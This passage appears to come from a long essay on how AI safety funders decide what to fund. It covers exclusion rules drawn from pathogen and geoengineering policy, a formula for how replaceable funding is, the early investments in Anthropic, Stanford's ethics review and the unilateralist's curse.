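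Checking is much stricter than in Britain. Researchers must state in writing whether their project falls within the definitions, a university official certifies the application, and the funding agency looks for cases they missed. Each year, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers reported no problem. Violators can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

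The policy has stopped work. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, 40 projects that agencies suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, confirmed the pause in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The pause will last until NIH issues detailed requirements and the review body exists. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to produce guidance, and another gives them 180. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* puts implementation in mid-November, which matches the shorter period.

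Critics mostly object to the wording. In a statement quoted by CIDRAP, the American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broadly defined categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said that officials could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The virologist Wain-Hobson defends the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, arguing that no list can cover everything biologists will think of, so the doubtful cases need discussion. He is right about lists, and that is a reason to have good reviewers, but it does not help a tuberculosis researcher who has already waited a year to find out whether the policy covers a project.

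### Climate cooling and gene drives

Some funders of technologies used outdoors have set conditions in advance instead of excluding the work. In 2025 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of ambitious research, began a programme on ways to cool the planet, such as making clouds reflect more sunlight. ARIA will not fund deployment. It allows an outdoor experiment only if models and indoor tests cannot answer the question, and the experiment must be small, short and reversible. Before the experiment starts, the team must publish an assessment of its environmental effects and consult people nearby. An independent committee oversees the experiments.

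These conditions change how researchers design a test. For example, a team studying how mineral dust behaves high in the atmosphere can send up a tiny sample on a balloon and bring it back without releasing any. But opponents worry more about where the research leads than about the dust. Hundreds of academics expect successful tests to create pressure for deployment, so they have backed a proposed international agreement under which governments would not fund the development of sunlight-reflecting technology or allow outdoor tests. ARIA argues that governments may one day consider cooling the planet in an emergency, and would have no data to guide them if this research isn't done. Making experiments smaller cannot settle this disagreement, because even a harmless test could strengthen the case for deployment.

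A gene drive spreads a genetic change through a whole wild population, for instance to make mosquitoes unable to carry malaria. In 2017 a group of sponsors and supporters of this research, including Wellcome and the Gates Foundation, published shared principles in *Science*. They committed to good science for the public benefit, safety and sound governance, openness, early engagement with affected communities, and training for people in the countries concerned. The sponsors apply the principles themselves, without outside enforcement, so it is difficult to name a project that the principles stopped. They do make it harder for a sponsor to justify a release that local people have not discussed.

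Campaigners wanted a moratorium instead, since a gene drive could cross borders and might be irreversible. Supporters of the principles reply that malaria already kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, and that research can proceed in stages, starting in sealed laboratories. Working in stages offers protection here because the dangerous step, release into the wild, comes late and is easy to recognise.

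### Where AI funders could draw a line

Open Philanthropy's call for agent benchmarks excluded proposals mainly aimed at building better agents. This is probably the clearest exclusion from an AI safety funder. It depended on the applicant's main aim and applied only to that call, so it did not commit the funder to refusing capabilities work elsewhere.

A general exclusion of capabilities work would be far harder to apply than the rule on mirror cells. Ordinary evolution cannot produce a mirror organism, so a laboratory would have to build one deliberately, through expensive steps that a funder can name in advance. Useful research on mirror molecules can stop well before those steps. AI capabilities, however, improve by degrees, often through work with another purpose, such as RLHF. Even in hindsight, Christiano and Habryka could not agree on how much RLHF had sped up AI, and a programme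 officer reading the proposal in 2017 could hardly have judged this better.

The table applies five possible rules to that research and to the version of the previous section's invented benchmark in which the university publishes its recordings of experts at work.

| Rule | RLHF research at OpenAI in 2017 | Benchmark with published recordings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No work whose main aim is better capabilities | Allowed, since the aim was supervision | Allowed, since the aim is measurement | Applicants describe their own aims |
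| No work likely to improve capabilities | Refused, if the reviewer foresaw the product | Probably refused | Also refuses much useful safety research |
| No grants to frontier developers | Refused, if the funder already saw OpenAI as one | Allowed | Developers can still use what others publish |
| No training of models above a set amount of computing power | Allowed | Allowed | Misses cheap methods with large effects |
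| No publication of ready-made training material | Mostly unaffected | Refused unless the recordings stay private | Misses methods that spread through papers |

The second rule comes closest to what a worried funder wants to prevent, but like the American policy on pathogens, it defines forbidden work by its likely outcome. Reviewers have to guess at that outcome, and cautious ones may block work the rule was not meant to exclude. The last three rules cover less, but anyone can check whether an applicant has followed them. A funder should base its exclusions on things it can observe, such as who receives the money and what the team will release, and judge the effect on capabilities case by case.

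The American policy also shows how a boundary drawn for another field can fail to cover AI. It does not forbid purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents on a computer, unless a country or organisation on a government list of concern takes part. The ban applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor AI in hazardous biology without banning it. An AI funder could close part of that gap by refusing to pay for the open release of models trained to design dangerous pathogens. That rule is narrow enough to apply and would not hinder most safety researchers.

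The other requirement is that other funders keep to the rule, which is where AI differs most from mirror life. Investors are eager to fund more capable AI, while a mirror bacterium has no obvious customers. Even the low end of Habryka's figure for AI investment in 2023 is more than 500 times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. A promising agent company that a foundation turns down will probably raise the money elsewhere within weeks.

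A foundation that refuses a grant will rarely stop commercially attractive work, but it can stop work that no one else will fund. For example, a company might pay for recordings of experts but would want to keep them private, so a university that wants to publish them may need a grant. Refusing also keeps the foundation's name out of a developer's recruitment material, even if the developer finds the money elsewhere.

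Funders can also set rules about work they don't fund. The American policy covers only federally funded research, but universities that take federal money for biology must report each year any banned type of research that others pay for. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow it, though strongly, and warns that ignoring it may affect their eligibility for federal money later. A philanthropic funder could likewise ask a university laboratory to disclose its contracts with AI developers. This works on recipients who need the grant, which includes most academic groups but hardly any frontier developers.

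AI changes quickly, so any exclusion should have a review date. The American policy requires a review at least every four years, which would be far too slow for AI. An annual review would be more sensible. Funders should also publish the reasons for each exclusion beside it, so that applicants can point out when those reasons no longer hold.

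## Estimating what the money changes

Exclusion rules cover only the clearest cases. For every other proposal, a funder has to estimate what its money would change, which depends on what would happen if it said no. Its money is replaceable to the extent that somebody else would have supplied it. Suppose an AI company wants $10 million and three investors have already offered to pay. If a foundation pays instead, the company does the same work on the same schedule, so the foundation causes very little of the good or harm that follows.

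Other funders would rarely replace the foundation's money completely. Without the foundation, the company might raise less, wait six months, or accept an investor who demands faster growth. Early funding can also attract money that would not otherwise have come, as when a respected investor leads a funding round and others follow. In that case, the funder has caused more work than its own money paid for.

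A grant's effect also depends on where the displaced money goes. If a foundation pays for a project that another safety funder would have covered, that funder can support a different safety group. If the foundation displaces a venture capital firm, the firm may invest in a competing AI company.

To estimate how replaceable its money is, a funder can ask whom else the applicant has approached and what the team will do if everyone refuses. It can also look up what happened to similar applicants it turned down. Applicants have a reason to say that nobody else will pay, because it makes the grant sound more important. If a funder wants to support a risky project, it has a reason to believe that someone else would pay, because any harm would then have happened without its grant.

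### A formula for the estimate

A simple formula keeps these considerations apart:

value = I + (1 − r)(pB − qH) − S

- **I** is the benefit of any influence the funder gains over the recipient, for example through a board seat.
- **r** is the share of the money's effect that others would replace, from 0 (nobody else would pay) to 1 (others would pay in full and just as soon). It falls below 0 if the grant attracts extra money.
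- **p** is the chance that the work produces a benefit, and **B** is the size of that benefit.
- **q** is the chance that the work causes harm, and **H** is the size of that harm.
- **S** is the cost of appearing to endorse the recipient.

The middle term is the expected benefit of the work minus its expected harm, counting only the part that would not have happened without the grant. Influence and endorsement are outside the brackets because a replacement investor would not bring this funder's judgement or reputation. The influence term, I, should be smaller if another funder would have used the board seat equally well.

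Now take an invented grant to an AI developer, and measure everything in units of one year's work by a good safety research group. Influence is worth 3, and endorsement costs 1. The work has a 50 percent chance of a benefit of 40, so pB is 20, and a 10 percent chance of a harm of 300, so qH is 30. If others would replace 90 percent of the money, the grant is worth

3 + (1 − 0.9) × (20 − 30) − 1 = +1.

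If others would replace only half of it, the grant is worth

3 + (1 − 0.5) × (20 − 30) − 1 = −3.

The developer's work does more expected harm than good in both cases. The grant has a positive expected value in the first case only because most of the work would go ahead anyway and the funder's influence improves the work a little. So the decision depends on a claim about what other investors would have done, which is difficult to check even afterwards.

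A funder should therefore report the break-even values as well as the total. The table starts from the version of the grant worth +1 and changes one figure at a time.

| Quantity | Value in the example | The grant becomes harmful if it |
|---|---|---|
| Influence (I) | 3 | falls below 2 |
| Share others would replace (r) | 90 percent | falls below 80 percent |
| Expected benefit of the work (pB) | 20 | falls below 10 |
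| Chance of harm (q) | 10 percent | rises above about 13 percent |
| Size of harm (H) | 300 | rises above 400 |
| Cost of endorsement (S) | 1 | rises above 2 |

A board that sees only "+1" will probably approve the grant. If it also sees the table, it can ask whether anyone can tell a 10 percent chance of harm from a 13 percent one, and almost certainly no one can. The figures also affect one another, so if others would replace only half the money, the chance of harm has to stay below 8 percent.

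The formula becomes dangerous when r is close to 1, because the middle term disappears and only influence minus endorsement remains. An investor who followed it would then fund any project, however harmful, as long as other people were eager to pay for it and the investor got a useful seat. This is one reason to keep some exclusion rules that no calculation can override.

Replaceability also reduces the credit for good work. A funder that counts less of the harm because others would have paid must count less of the benefit too. If the chance of harm in the example were about 3 percent, qH would be 10 and the work would be clearly beneficial. The grant would then be worth 7 if others would replace half the money, but only 3 if they would replace 90 percent.

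So far the formula compares making the grant with not spending the money. The funder should also subtract the value of the best other use of the money. If the same sum would pay for independent safety research worth 2, the grant that looked worth +1 is a net loss of 1. The funder has to estimate the value of that alternative in the same way, since somebody else might have paid for the research anyway. An investment is different because the money may come back with a profit. The investor can add the value of whatever good the profit will pay for, but should still subtract the value of what the money could have done while it was tied up.

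### The early investments in Anthropic

The best-known test of this reasoning came when several people worried about AI invested in Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the first funding round, which Dustin Moskovitz joined. EA Forum's *Anthropic* entry lists James McClave, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the other investors. Tallinn invested again in 2022. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, citing Forbes, puts his total investment at about $60 million.

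By then, Tallinn had warned for more than a decade that AI could kill everyone. ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*, which summarises a September 2026 Wall Street Journal profile, describes his 2011 call with Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, who later became Anthropic's chief executive. Tallinn compared working on the danger to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that the bomb might not exist, and that trying to defuse it might set it off.

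Tallinn's main defence of the investment is that the money was replaceable. He says that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that without him Anthropic would have taken venture capital from the start, as other companies founded by former OpenAI staff did. It might even have got a better price for its shares. In Ärileht's *Amazon teeb megainvesteeringu ettevõttesse, mille varajane investor on Jaan Tallinn* (2023), he recalled that venture capitalists were queuing to invest.

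Later events fit this account without proving it. Google put $300 million into Anthropic by early 2023, and Amazon announced up to $4 billion that September. But ChatGPT had made AI companies more fashionable by 2023 than they were in spring 2021. One critic of the investments argued that early investors make much more difference than later ones. Another pressed Tallinn on the harm the company might have done, but accepted that it could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists anyway. So r was probably high, though perhaps not as high as Tallinn thinks.

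He also hoped to replace worse investors. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). By his account in Ärileht, he argued hard that Anthropic should not take venture capital, because venture capitalists owe their own investors a profit and can't stop halfway if the work starts to look dangerous. This influence belongs in I. It also complicates the claim about replaceability, because venture capital would have replaced the amount but, if Tallinn is right about venture capitalists, would have produced a more reckless company.

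Tallinn seems to have had modest influence afterwards. He turned down a board seat and, according to Semafor, argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he trusted to represent his worries. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Steve Hsu that a seat would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation he co-founded. He also said that each stakeholder had "less and less voice" as Anthropic grew, and that he didn't think he could make any AI company do something it didn't want to do.

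Tallinn had even less success at DeepMind, where he had been an early investor and adviser. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about the company, says in the Wall Street Journal profile that its founders did not want to listen to him and didn't. An investor who put a high value on influence over Anthropic in 2021 would have had to explain why it would be different from DeepMind.

However, Tallinn considers Anthropic more careful than its competitors. In 2023 he said it could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but had waited to deal with safety concerns. In 2026 he praised it for holding back Mythos, its most capable model at the time, and hoped this would ease the pressure on other companies to release theirs quickly. When Hsu asked whether he had helped bring about the delay, he said he had not done so directly. These delays may be a benefit of Anthropic's existence, and so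 count towards B, but they are poor evidence that an early investor had much influence.

### Competition and returns

The largest possible harm was that a new company would speed up the race to build powerful AI. Tallinn saw this at the time. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation".

In 2026 Tallinn told Hsu about a plan that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, once had. DeepMind would build a comfortable lead over everyone else, then stop at some point and use the lead to make its systems safe. Tallinn said the plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI existed, because people and ideas move between companies and keep them close together. Any company that slows down alone now drops out of the race while the others continue.

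That is a serious argument against founding Anthropic. But OpenAI had already broken DeepMind's lead by 2021, and xAI came later, so Anthropic was not solely responsible for the plan's failure. Tallinn says a world in which he had declined to invest doesn't seem obviously better to him, though he acknowledges that the difference may not be visible yet.

Tallinn's other defence is that he can spend the profits on AI safety. CzechCrunch valued his stake at $15.6 billion at Anthropic's listing price in November 2026, about 260 times what he had put in and roughly 15 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. According to ERR, his published list of donations shows about $170 million given to AI safety so far.

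Profits make a stronger case for investing than the rest of the formula, because r does not reduce them. If a venture capital firm had bought the shares instead, Anthropic might have developed in much the same way, but the firm would have kept the profits or given them to other causes. Tallinn adds that his donations will be most needed if AI advances quickly, which is when AI shares are worth most. His business partner, Rauno Miljand, is content whether the shares rise or fall. He says in the Wall Street Journal profile that if Anthropic's value fell to zero, humanity would probably have gained some extra years before AI became more capable than people.

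This works as a hedge only if buying the shares does little to bring powerful AI closer. If no one else would have supplied the money, the investor helped to create the emergency that the profits are meant to deal with. The profits may also arrive too late. Tallinn has acknowledged that investing in start-ups and giving away the proceeds doesn't work well if powerful AI comes very soon, because he can't sell the shares in time. For now, he can't sell them because of a lock-up agreement, which stops early shareholders from selling for some months after the listing.

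The profits also should not count for much in judging the original decision. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, citing CNBC, reports that people familiar with the investment say Tallinn did not expect it to make money. He told Ärileht much the same, in effect calling it a charitable use of his money. His reasons in 2021 were that his money was replaceable and that investing would give him influence, and the influence has been disappointing. If he now spends billions well, the investment may still turn out to have been good for the world, but a funder copying his method should not assume its own shares will rise 260-fold.

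### Why Wei Dai declined

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round. He did not want to signal that starting another AI developer was a good idea, or that he expected Anthropic's leaders to be careful enough. The company had invited several people known for worrying about AI risk, and it seemed to him to want their implicit endorsement.

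He considered a kinder explanation, that Anthropic wanted such people to hold it to account. But as he recalls the terms, investors like him would have put their money into a separate legal vehicle, whose manager would have voted on their behalf. This manager wasn't known for being very concerned about AI risk. Anthropic told him that such arrangements are common for technology start-ups. He accepted that, but pointed out that other arrangements let small investors keep their votes. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

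For an investor in this position, I is close to zero. With the other figures from the example, the investment is then worth

0 + (1 − 0.9) × (20 − 30) − 1 = −2.

Even if others would replace all of the money, the result is −1, because the investor has added their good reputation to the company's and gained no influence in return. Tallinn and Wei Dai could therefore agree about how easily Anthropic could raise money and still reach opposite decisions, because only one of them had any prospect of influencing the company.

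Some readers thought Wei Dai was too strict. One replied that he could have invested and said publicly that it was not an endorsement, since his money was trivial beside the company's other funding. A critic of the investments answered that investors who criticize a company are likely to be excluded from later funding rounds, and stand to lose money if they support regulation that hurts it.

Tallinn's conduct is partial evidence against that answer. After his 2022 investment, he told Semafor that he was not sure anyone should be doing what Anthropic does, and said he was disappointed that it had not signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. But he was already very rich, and a smaller investor might find it harder to speak out.

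The same critic argued that most of Anthropic's early staff joined because people concerned about safety seemed to approve of it. If so, S is much larger than 1, and in the example the investment becomes harmful once S exceeds 2. Tallinn thinks it plausible that safety-minded investors helped with the first hires, but says he is unsure. In his 2026 interview with Hsu, he said that leaders who acknowledge the dangers of AI seem more legitimate to their teams. He cited the billions Mark Zuckerberg had spent attracting researchers to Meta as some evidence that dismissing the dangers costs money.

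If admitting the danger helps a company hire, support from people well known for worrying about it probably helps too. The defence of the early investments is weakest here, because a venture capital firm could have supplied the same money but could not have given worried engineers the same reassurance.

Tallinn agreed that investing signals approval. He hesitated over this at the time and discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky. One critic suggested that investors who think a company might do more harm than good, but invest because others would anyway, should publish their concerns beforehand. Engineers thinking of applying could then read them, and the public could later compare them with what the company did. This seems a good idea, and it would be easy for foundations, which publish their reasons for grants more often than investors publish their reasons for investing.

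### When many funders reason the same way

Each investor may be right that others would replace the money and still be part of a group whose money nobody would replace. Suppose five like-minded investors each provide a fifth of a funding round, and the figures in the example apply to each fifth. If one of them withdraws, newcomers replace 90 percent of that fifth. Replacements become scarcer as more investors leave, so newcomers replace 70 percent of the next fifth, then 50, 30 and 10 percent. The five shares are then worth +1, −1, −3, −5 and −7, which add up to

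1 − 1 − 3 − 5 − 7 = −15.

Each of the five investors can truthfully say that most of their money would be replaced if they left and the other four stayed. All five therefore invest, and together they do considerable harm.

Tallinn has conceded that this kind of criticism is fair. He put it in terms of functional decision theory, which holds that an agent should choose as if it were choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. He uses the name loosely, to mean considering what happens if similar people follow the same policy, instead of considering single acts. He noted that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute had in practice followed policies similar to his.

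Wei Dai, whose refusal had prompted the concession, did not want to use the theory to justify refusing. He said he was very confused about how to apply it, and guessed that people's decisions are barely linked in the way it requires, because people differ in their ethics, their tolerance for risk and their views on AI. He relied mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense morality.

The argument also holds under ordinary decision theory, because the investors in Anthropic's first round were few and several moved in the same circles, so they could have talked and decided as a group. Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic. Teraz może zostać jednym z największych wygranych* (2026) reports that effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to try to do as much good as possible, helped supply a large part of Anthropic's early venture capital. The useful estimate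 was how much of the money outsiders would have replaced if the whole group had refused to invest.

Tallinn answers that ordinary venture capital would have replaced all of the money. If outsiders would have covered 90 percent of every share, all five investments in the example would be worth +1, and the group would do no harm by investing. One critic thought that losing people would have hurt Anthropic more than losing money, and that the company might have lost much of its support if the whole community concerned about AI safety had opposed it. The critic admitted that this opposition would have alienated the founders, and that the community would have lost its influence over them and any profits.

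Tallinn says he is open to a better policy, but that it would have to account for how easily AI founders raise money and how much his giving depends on his wealth. Funders facing a similar choice could begin by calculating r twice, once for their own refusal and once for a refusal by every funder likely to think as they do. If the two figures support opposite decisions, they should talk to the other funders before anyone pays.

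### How often grants do good

Speaking personally, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's future, once told a potential donor that nobody could show that donating was definitely net positive, because that would not be true. The grantmaker doubted that any action meant to improve the long-term future could have much more than a 60 to 70 percent chance of doing more good than harm, and thought the most obvious way for the fund to do harm was to advance AI capabilities more than safety.

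These figures are guesses. The grantmaker warned readers not to rely on them and thought almost any figure from just over 50 percent to 90 percent was defensible. They are based on the idea that a grant helps only if a long series of uncertain steps goes as planned. Another participant in the discussion listed ways even good safety research could backfire. For example, a developer might respond to a safety improvement by building a more powerful system than it would otherwise have risked.

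Many small bets can still add up to a good portfolio. Imagine 100 independent grants, each with a 65 percent chance of doing one unit of good and a 35 percent chance of doing one unit of harm. The expected total is

100 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 30,

and the chance that the total comes out positive is above 99 percent.

The grantmaker did not think conditions were this favorable. One very bad grant could wipe out the good that all the others had done. Grants also tend to rest on the same beliefs, so one mistaken belief could make many of them harmful at once. In the extreme case, where all 100 grants succeed or fail together, the chance of a positive total falls back to 65 percent, and making more grants on the same theory would not raise it.

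A high chance of doing good is not enough to justify a grant either. The invented grant to an AI developer turns out well at least nine times in ten, because there is a 90 percent chance that the work causes no harm, and the funder's influence then outweighs the harm of endorsing the developer even if the work brings no benefit. Yet if others would replace only half the money, the grant's expected value is −3, because the possible harm from the work is so large. A funder that judges itself by how many of its grants went well would keep making this grant and would nearly always think it had chosen well.

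The grantmaker also admitted that the fund had not kept good track of its harmful grants and could not list the ten worst with estimates of the damage, though it was working on this. Without such a list, a funder cannot check whether its past guesses for q were too low.

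## Who reviews a proposal and how the decision is made

A programme officer who hopes to approve a grant can easily bias the estimate of what the grant would change. Somebody with less at stake should check that estimate before the funder decides.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has run a check of this kind on some of its AI research since 2020. American universities have ethics boards to protect the people who take part in studies, but under government rules these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Many AI projects have no human participants, so the boards often decline to review them.

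The Ethics and Society Review, described in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), looks at harm to everybody else. Researchers who apply to the university's AI institute for funding attach a statement of a page or more. In it they describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain what they will do about those risks. The instructions ask them to imagine that somebody else builds on the work, or that a company outside their control copies it.

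The institute first chooses the proposals it wants to fund on their merits, then sends them to a panel of faculty members from fields ranging from computer science to anthropology. At least two panellists read each proposal, one from the applicant's broad field and one with a different perspective. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments, but the applicant sees only the comments. After discussing the most worrying cases, the panel either recommends a project or asks the researchers to respond. The institute makes the final decision, but it releases no money until the process is over.

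Some early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began requiring applicants to say how they would address the risks they named. Even so, the panel sometimes accepted weak commitments. One team wanted to measure stress at work with sensors. It recognised that oppressive employers might use the technology for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the researchers explained how they would protect their own data, but this would not constrain a company that later sold the technology. They eventually promised to explain the privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper. The panel accepted this, although employers could ignore the advice.

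Another team, which was building models to analyse satellite images and similar data, acknowledged that authoritarian states could misuse its models but argued that they already had the resources to build their own. The panellists pointed out that this assumed such states would prefer other data and models to the team's. They let the project proceed without asking for a reply.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked the researchers behind all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and it eventually supported all 41 proposals. Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers of the small projects, and people from 23 of the 35 replied. Of those who replied, 58 percent said the review had influenced the design of their project. Everyone who replied was willing to use the review again,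 but 37 percent of those the panel had not asked to respond to concerns would do so only if required.

These figures are good evidence that researchers will tolerate such a review. The panellists also raised new issues in 26 of the 35 small projects, which is decent evidence that reviewers notice things applicants miss. The evidence that the review changes research is weaker. When Bernstein and colleagues interviewed 16 of the researchers, only four could name a specific change, though one of them was considering reorienting the whole project towards privacy. Six more expected the review to affect their work later. Nobody had recorded the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had chosen this funding because it came with an ethics review.

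By November 2024 the review had grown to cover more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter that Stanford's AI institute and the review's own team sent to the US National Science Foundation (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias came up as a risk in 80 percent of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61 percent.

Neither the first-year study nor the later count measured whether the reviews prevented harm. A study that did would have to follow reviewed projects and similar unreviewed ones for years and compare how other people used the results.

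The lists of risks also omit one that matters to AI safety funders, which is that a project might speed up AI capabilities. It is not among the 14 themes into which Bernstein and colleagues sorted the first year's concerns, or the seven common risks in the 2024 letter. Reviewers find the kinds of harm they know about, and Stanford chose a panel that knows a great deal about ethics, medicine and society. A funder that copies the process should add people who have trained models at a frontier developer, because they are more likely to recognise what a developer would find useful.

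The best evidence for the process is a project to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. Examples in the instructions helped the researchers see that their tool could also help someone design a poison. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor who used it, but the panel asked for more. The researchers consulted federal officials, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They then chose to return to the panel for help, which led the review's staff to develop a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. This would probably not have happened if the reviewers could only approve or reject the proposal.

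### Two ways of combining reviewers' opinions

Stanford's panel settles hard cases through discussion. Some AI safety funders also use a formula, and their choice of formula affects how much weight one worried reviewer's view carries.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) decides by averaging its managers' scores. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, one manager investigates an application, writes an assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5. The other managers may then read both and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, likely between 2.5 and 3. Other reviewers check matters such as charity law only after that, and nearly every application passes this check.

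Suppose four managers score the invented benchmark from earlier, in the version where the university publishes its recordings of experts at work. Three of them see a useful way to measure AI research ability and give it +5, +5 and +4. The fourth once trained agents at a developer, realises that the recordings would make excellent training material, and gives it −3. The average is

(5 + 5 + 4 − 3) / 4 = 2.75.

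If the threshold is 2.5, the fund pays. Scores of +3, +3, +3 and +2 would also average 2.75, but with those scores no manager thinks the project is harmful.

Averaging works well when reviewers have the same information and each misjudges it a little, because their errors tend to cancel out, but it works badly when one reviewer knows something the others don't. The scale adds to the problem because a manager can't score a project below −5, whether they fear a modest harm or a catastrophe. If four out of five managers give a project +5 and the fifth gives it −5, the average is still +3.

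ARM Fund tries to screen out grants with a high enough chance of doing great harm, and is particularly worried about faster AI progress and safety-washing. Its managers might well reject the benchmark if they discussed it, but averaging their scores does not require a discussion. A fund could fix this by holding back any grant with a negative score until the manager who gave that score has explained it and the others have scored the proposal again. It could also ask one manager to score each application without seeing the investigator's assessment, which may otherwise pull everyone's scores towards the investigator's view.

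The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives more weight to enthusiasm. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which twelve evaluators recommended how to distribute $34.3 million, most of it from Jaan Tallinn's promised grants and the rest from his pledges to match other donors. For each applicant, an evaluator draws a marginal value curve showing how much good they expect from each extra dollar. For example, an evaluator might value the first $1,000 for a project at 10 units, with the value of each further $1,000 falling in a straight line to zero at $200,000. After $80,000, another $1,000 is worth 6 units, so the evaluator would also begin to fund a second project whose value starts at 6.

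An evaluator from an earlier round said the software used the curves to simulate the evaluators taking turns, each giving $1,000 to the applicant they valued most at that point, until the money ran out. Tallinn also draws curves for the evaluators to determine how much money each one directs, and in 2025 he could adjust the final amounts. The 2025 round also included an artificial evaluator, which used the average of the other evaluators' curves and directed about a tenth of the money.

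The fund designed this method to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. In 2025, for example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received a recommendation of $1.61 million, of which $1.56 million came from a group of three evaluators and $46,000 from a group of six.

Under this method, the three managers who liked the benchmark could fund it from their own shares. The fourth could argue with them and refuse to contribute, but could not stop them. The fund lets evaluators publicly disown a recommendation. At least two did so for the company Ovelle Bio, which still received a recommendation of $667,000. But publishing the objection is useful because other funders can then ask about it, whereas an average hides it.

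This is hits-based giving implemented in software, and it has the same weakness when a project might do harm. For such projects, the fund could keep the curves but separately ask each evaluator whether the project would leave the world worse off. If anyone answered yes, the group would have to address the objection before the fund made the grant.

### The unilateralist's curse

One keen funder can get a proposal funded no matter how many other funders have refused it, just as one keen evaluator can inside a fund. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done the same and had not. Austin thought that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large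 areas of farmland.

Nobody in the model has to be selfish or biased. Each person estimates the value of a project with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the project is in fact harmful, and each of N people has a chance p of mistaking it for a good one. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five funders each have an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly approving a grant, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. With ten funders, it is 89 percent. The average estimate of a grant's value tends to get more accurate as more funders assess it, but the decision depends on the highest estimate, which gets further from the truth.

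If any one member of a group can block a project, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group turns down too many good projects. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and cite vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. The table shows how often five funders would make each kind of mistake under different decision rules if each funder has an independent 20 percent chance of misjudging any project, good or bad.

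| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project gets no money |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can fund it | 67% | 0.03% |
| One funder decides for all | 20% | 20% |
| Three of the five must agree | 6% | 6% |
| Any one of the five can veto it | 0.03% | 67% |

A majority vote looks best here, but the right rule depends on how bad the harm is. If half of all proposals are harmful and half are good, a majority vote gives better results than a veto as long as the damage from a harmful project is less than about 11 times the benefit of a good one. Above that, the veto is better because it hardly ever lets a harmful project through. Funders could sensibly use a veto for projects whose worst case is extreme and a majority vote for the rest.

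The figures hold only if the funders judge independently, but real funders read the same forums and consult the same experts. If all five always made the same mistakes, a harmful project would go ahead 20 percent of the time under every rule, so the curse would disappear but a vote would be no better than a single opinion.

**Sharing information** is the mildest remedy. Funders who tell each other what they know may come to agree, and if they don't, they can still make their own decisions. At present they seem to share too little. Coefficient Giving advertised for staff in a May 2026 forum post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. In the comments, one of the organisation's team leaders wrote that he knew specific things that made him pessimistic about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recent choices, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have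 made them. Another reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the fund which applicants it had doubts about.

Funders have good reasons to be cautious about sharing lists of the projects they turn down. Applicants tell funders things in confidence, and a list of risky projects might reach a donor who wants to fund them. A list that gave no reasons would also mislead people, because Coefficient Giving turns down projects it considers good when it thinks others are better. Some people in the field have suggested giving the refusals to a trusted third party. A funder with doubts about a project could ask this person whether anyone had turned it down, and then talk to whoever had.

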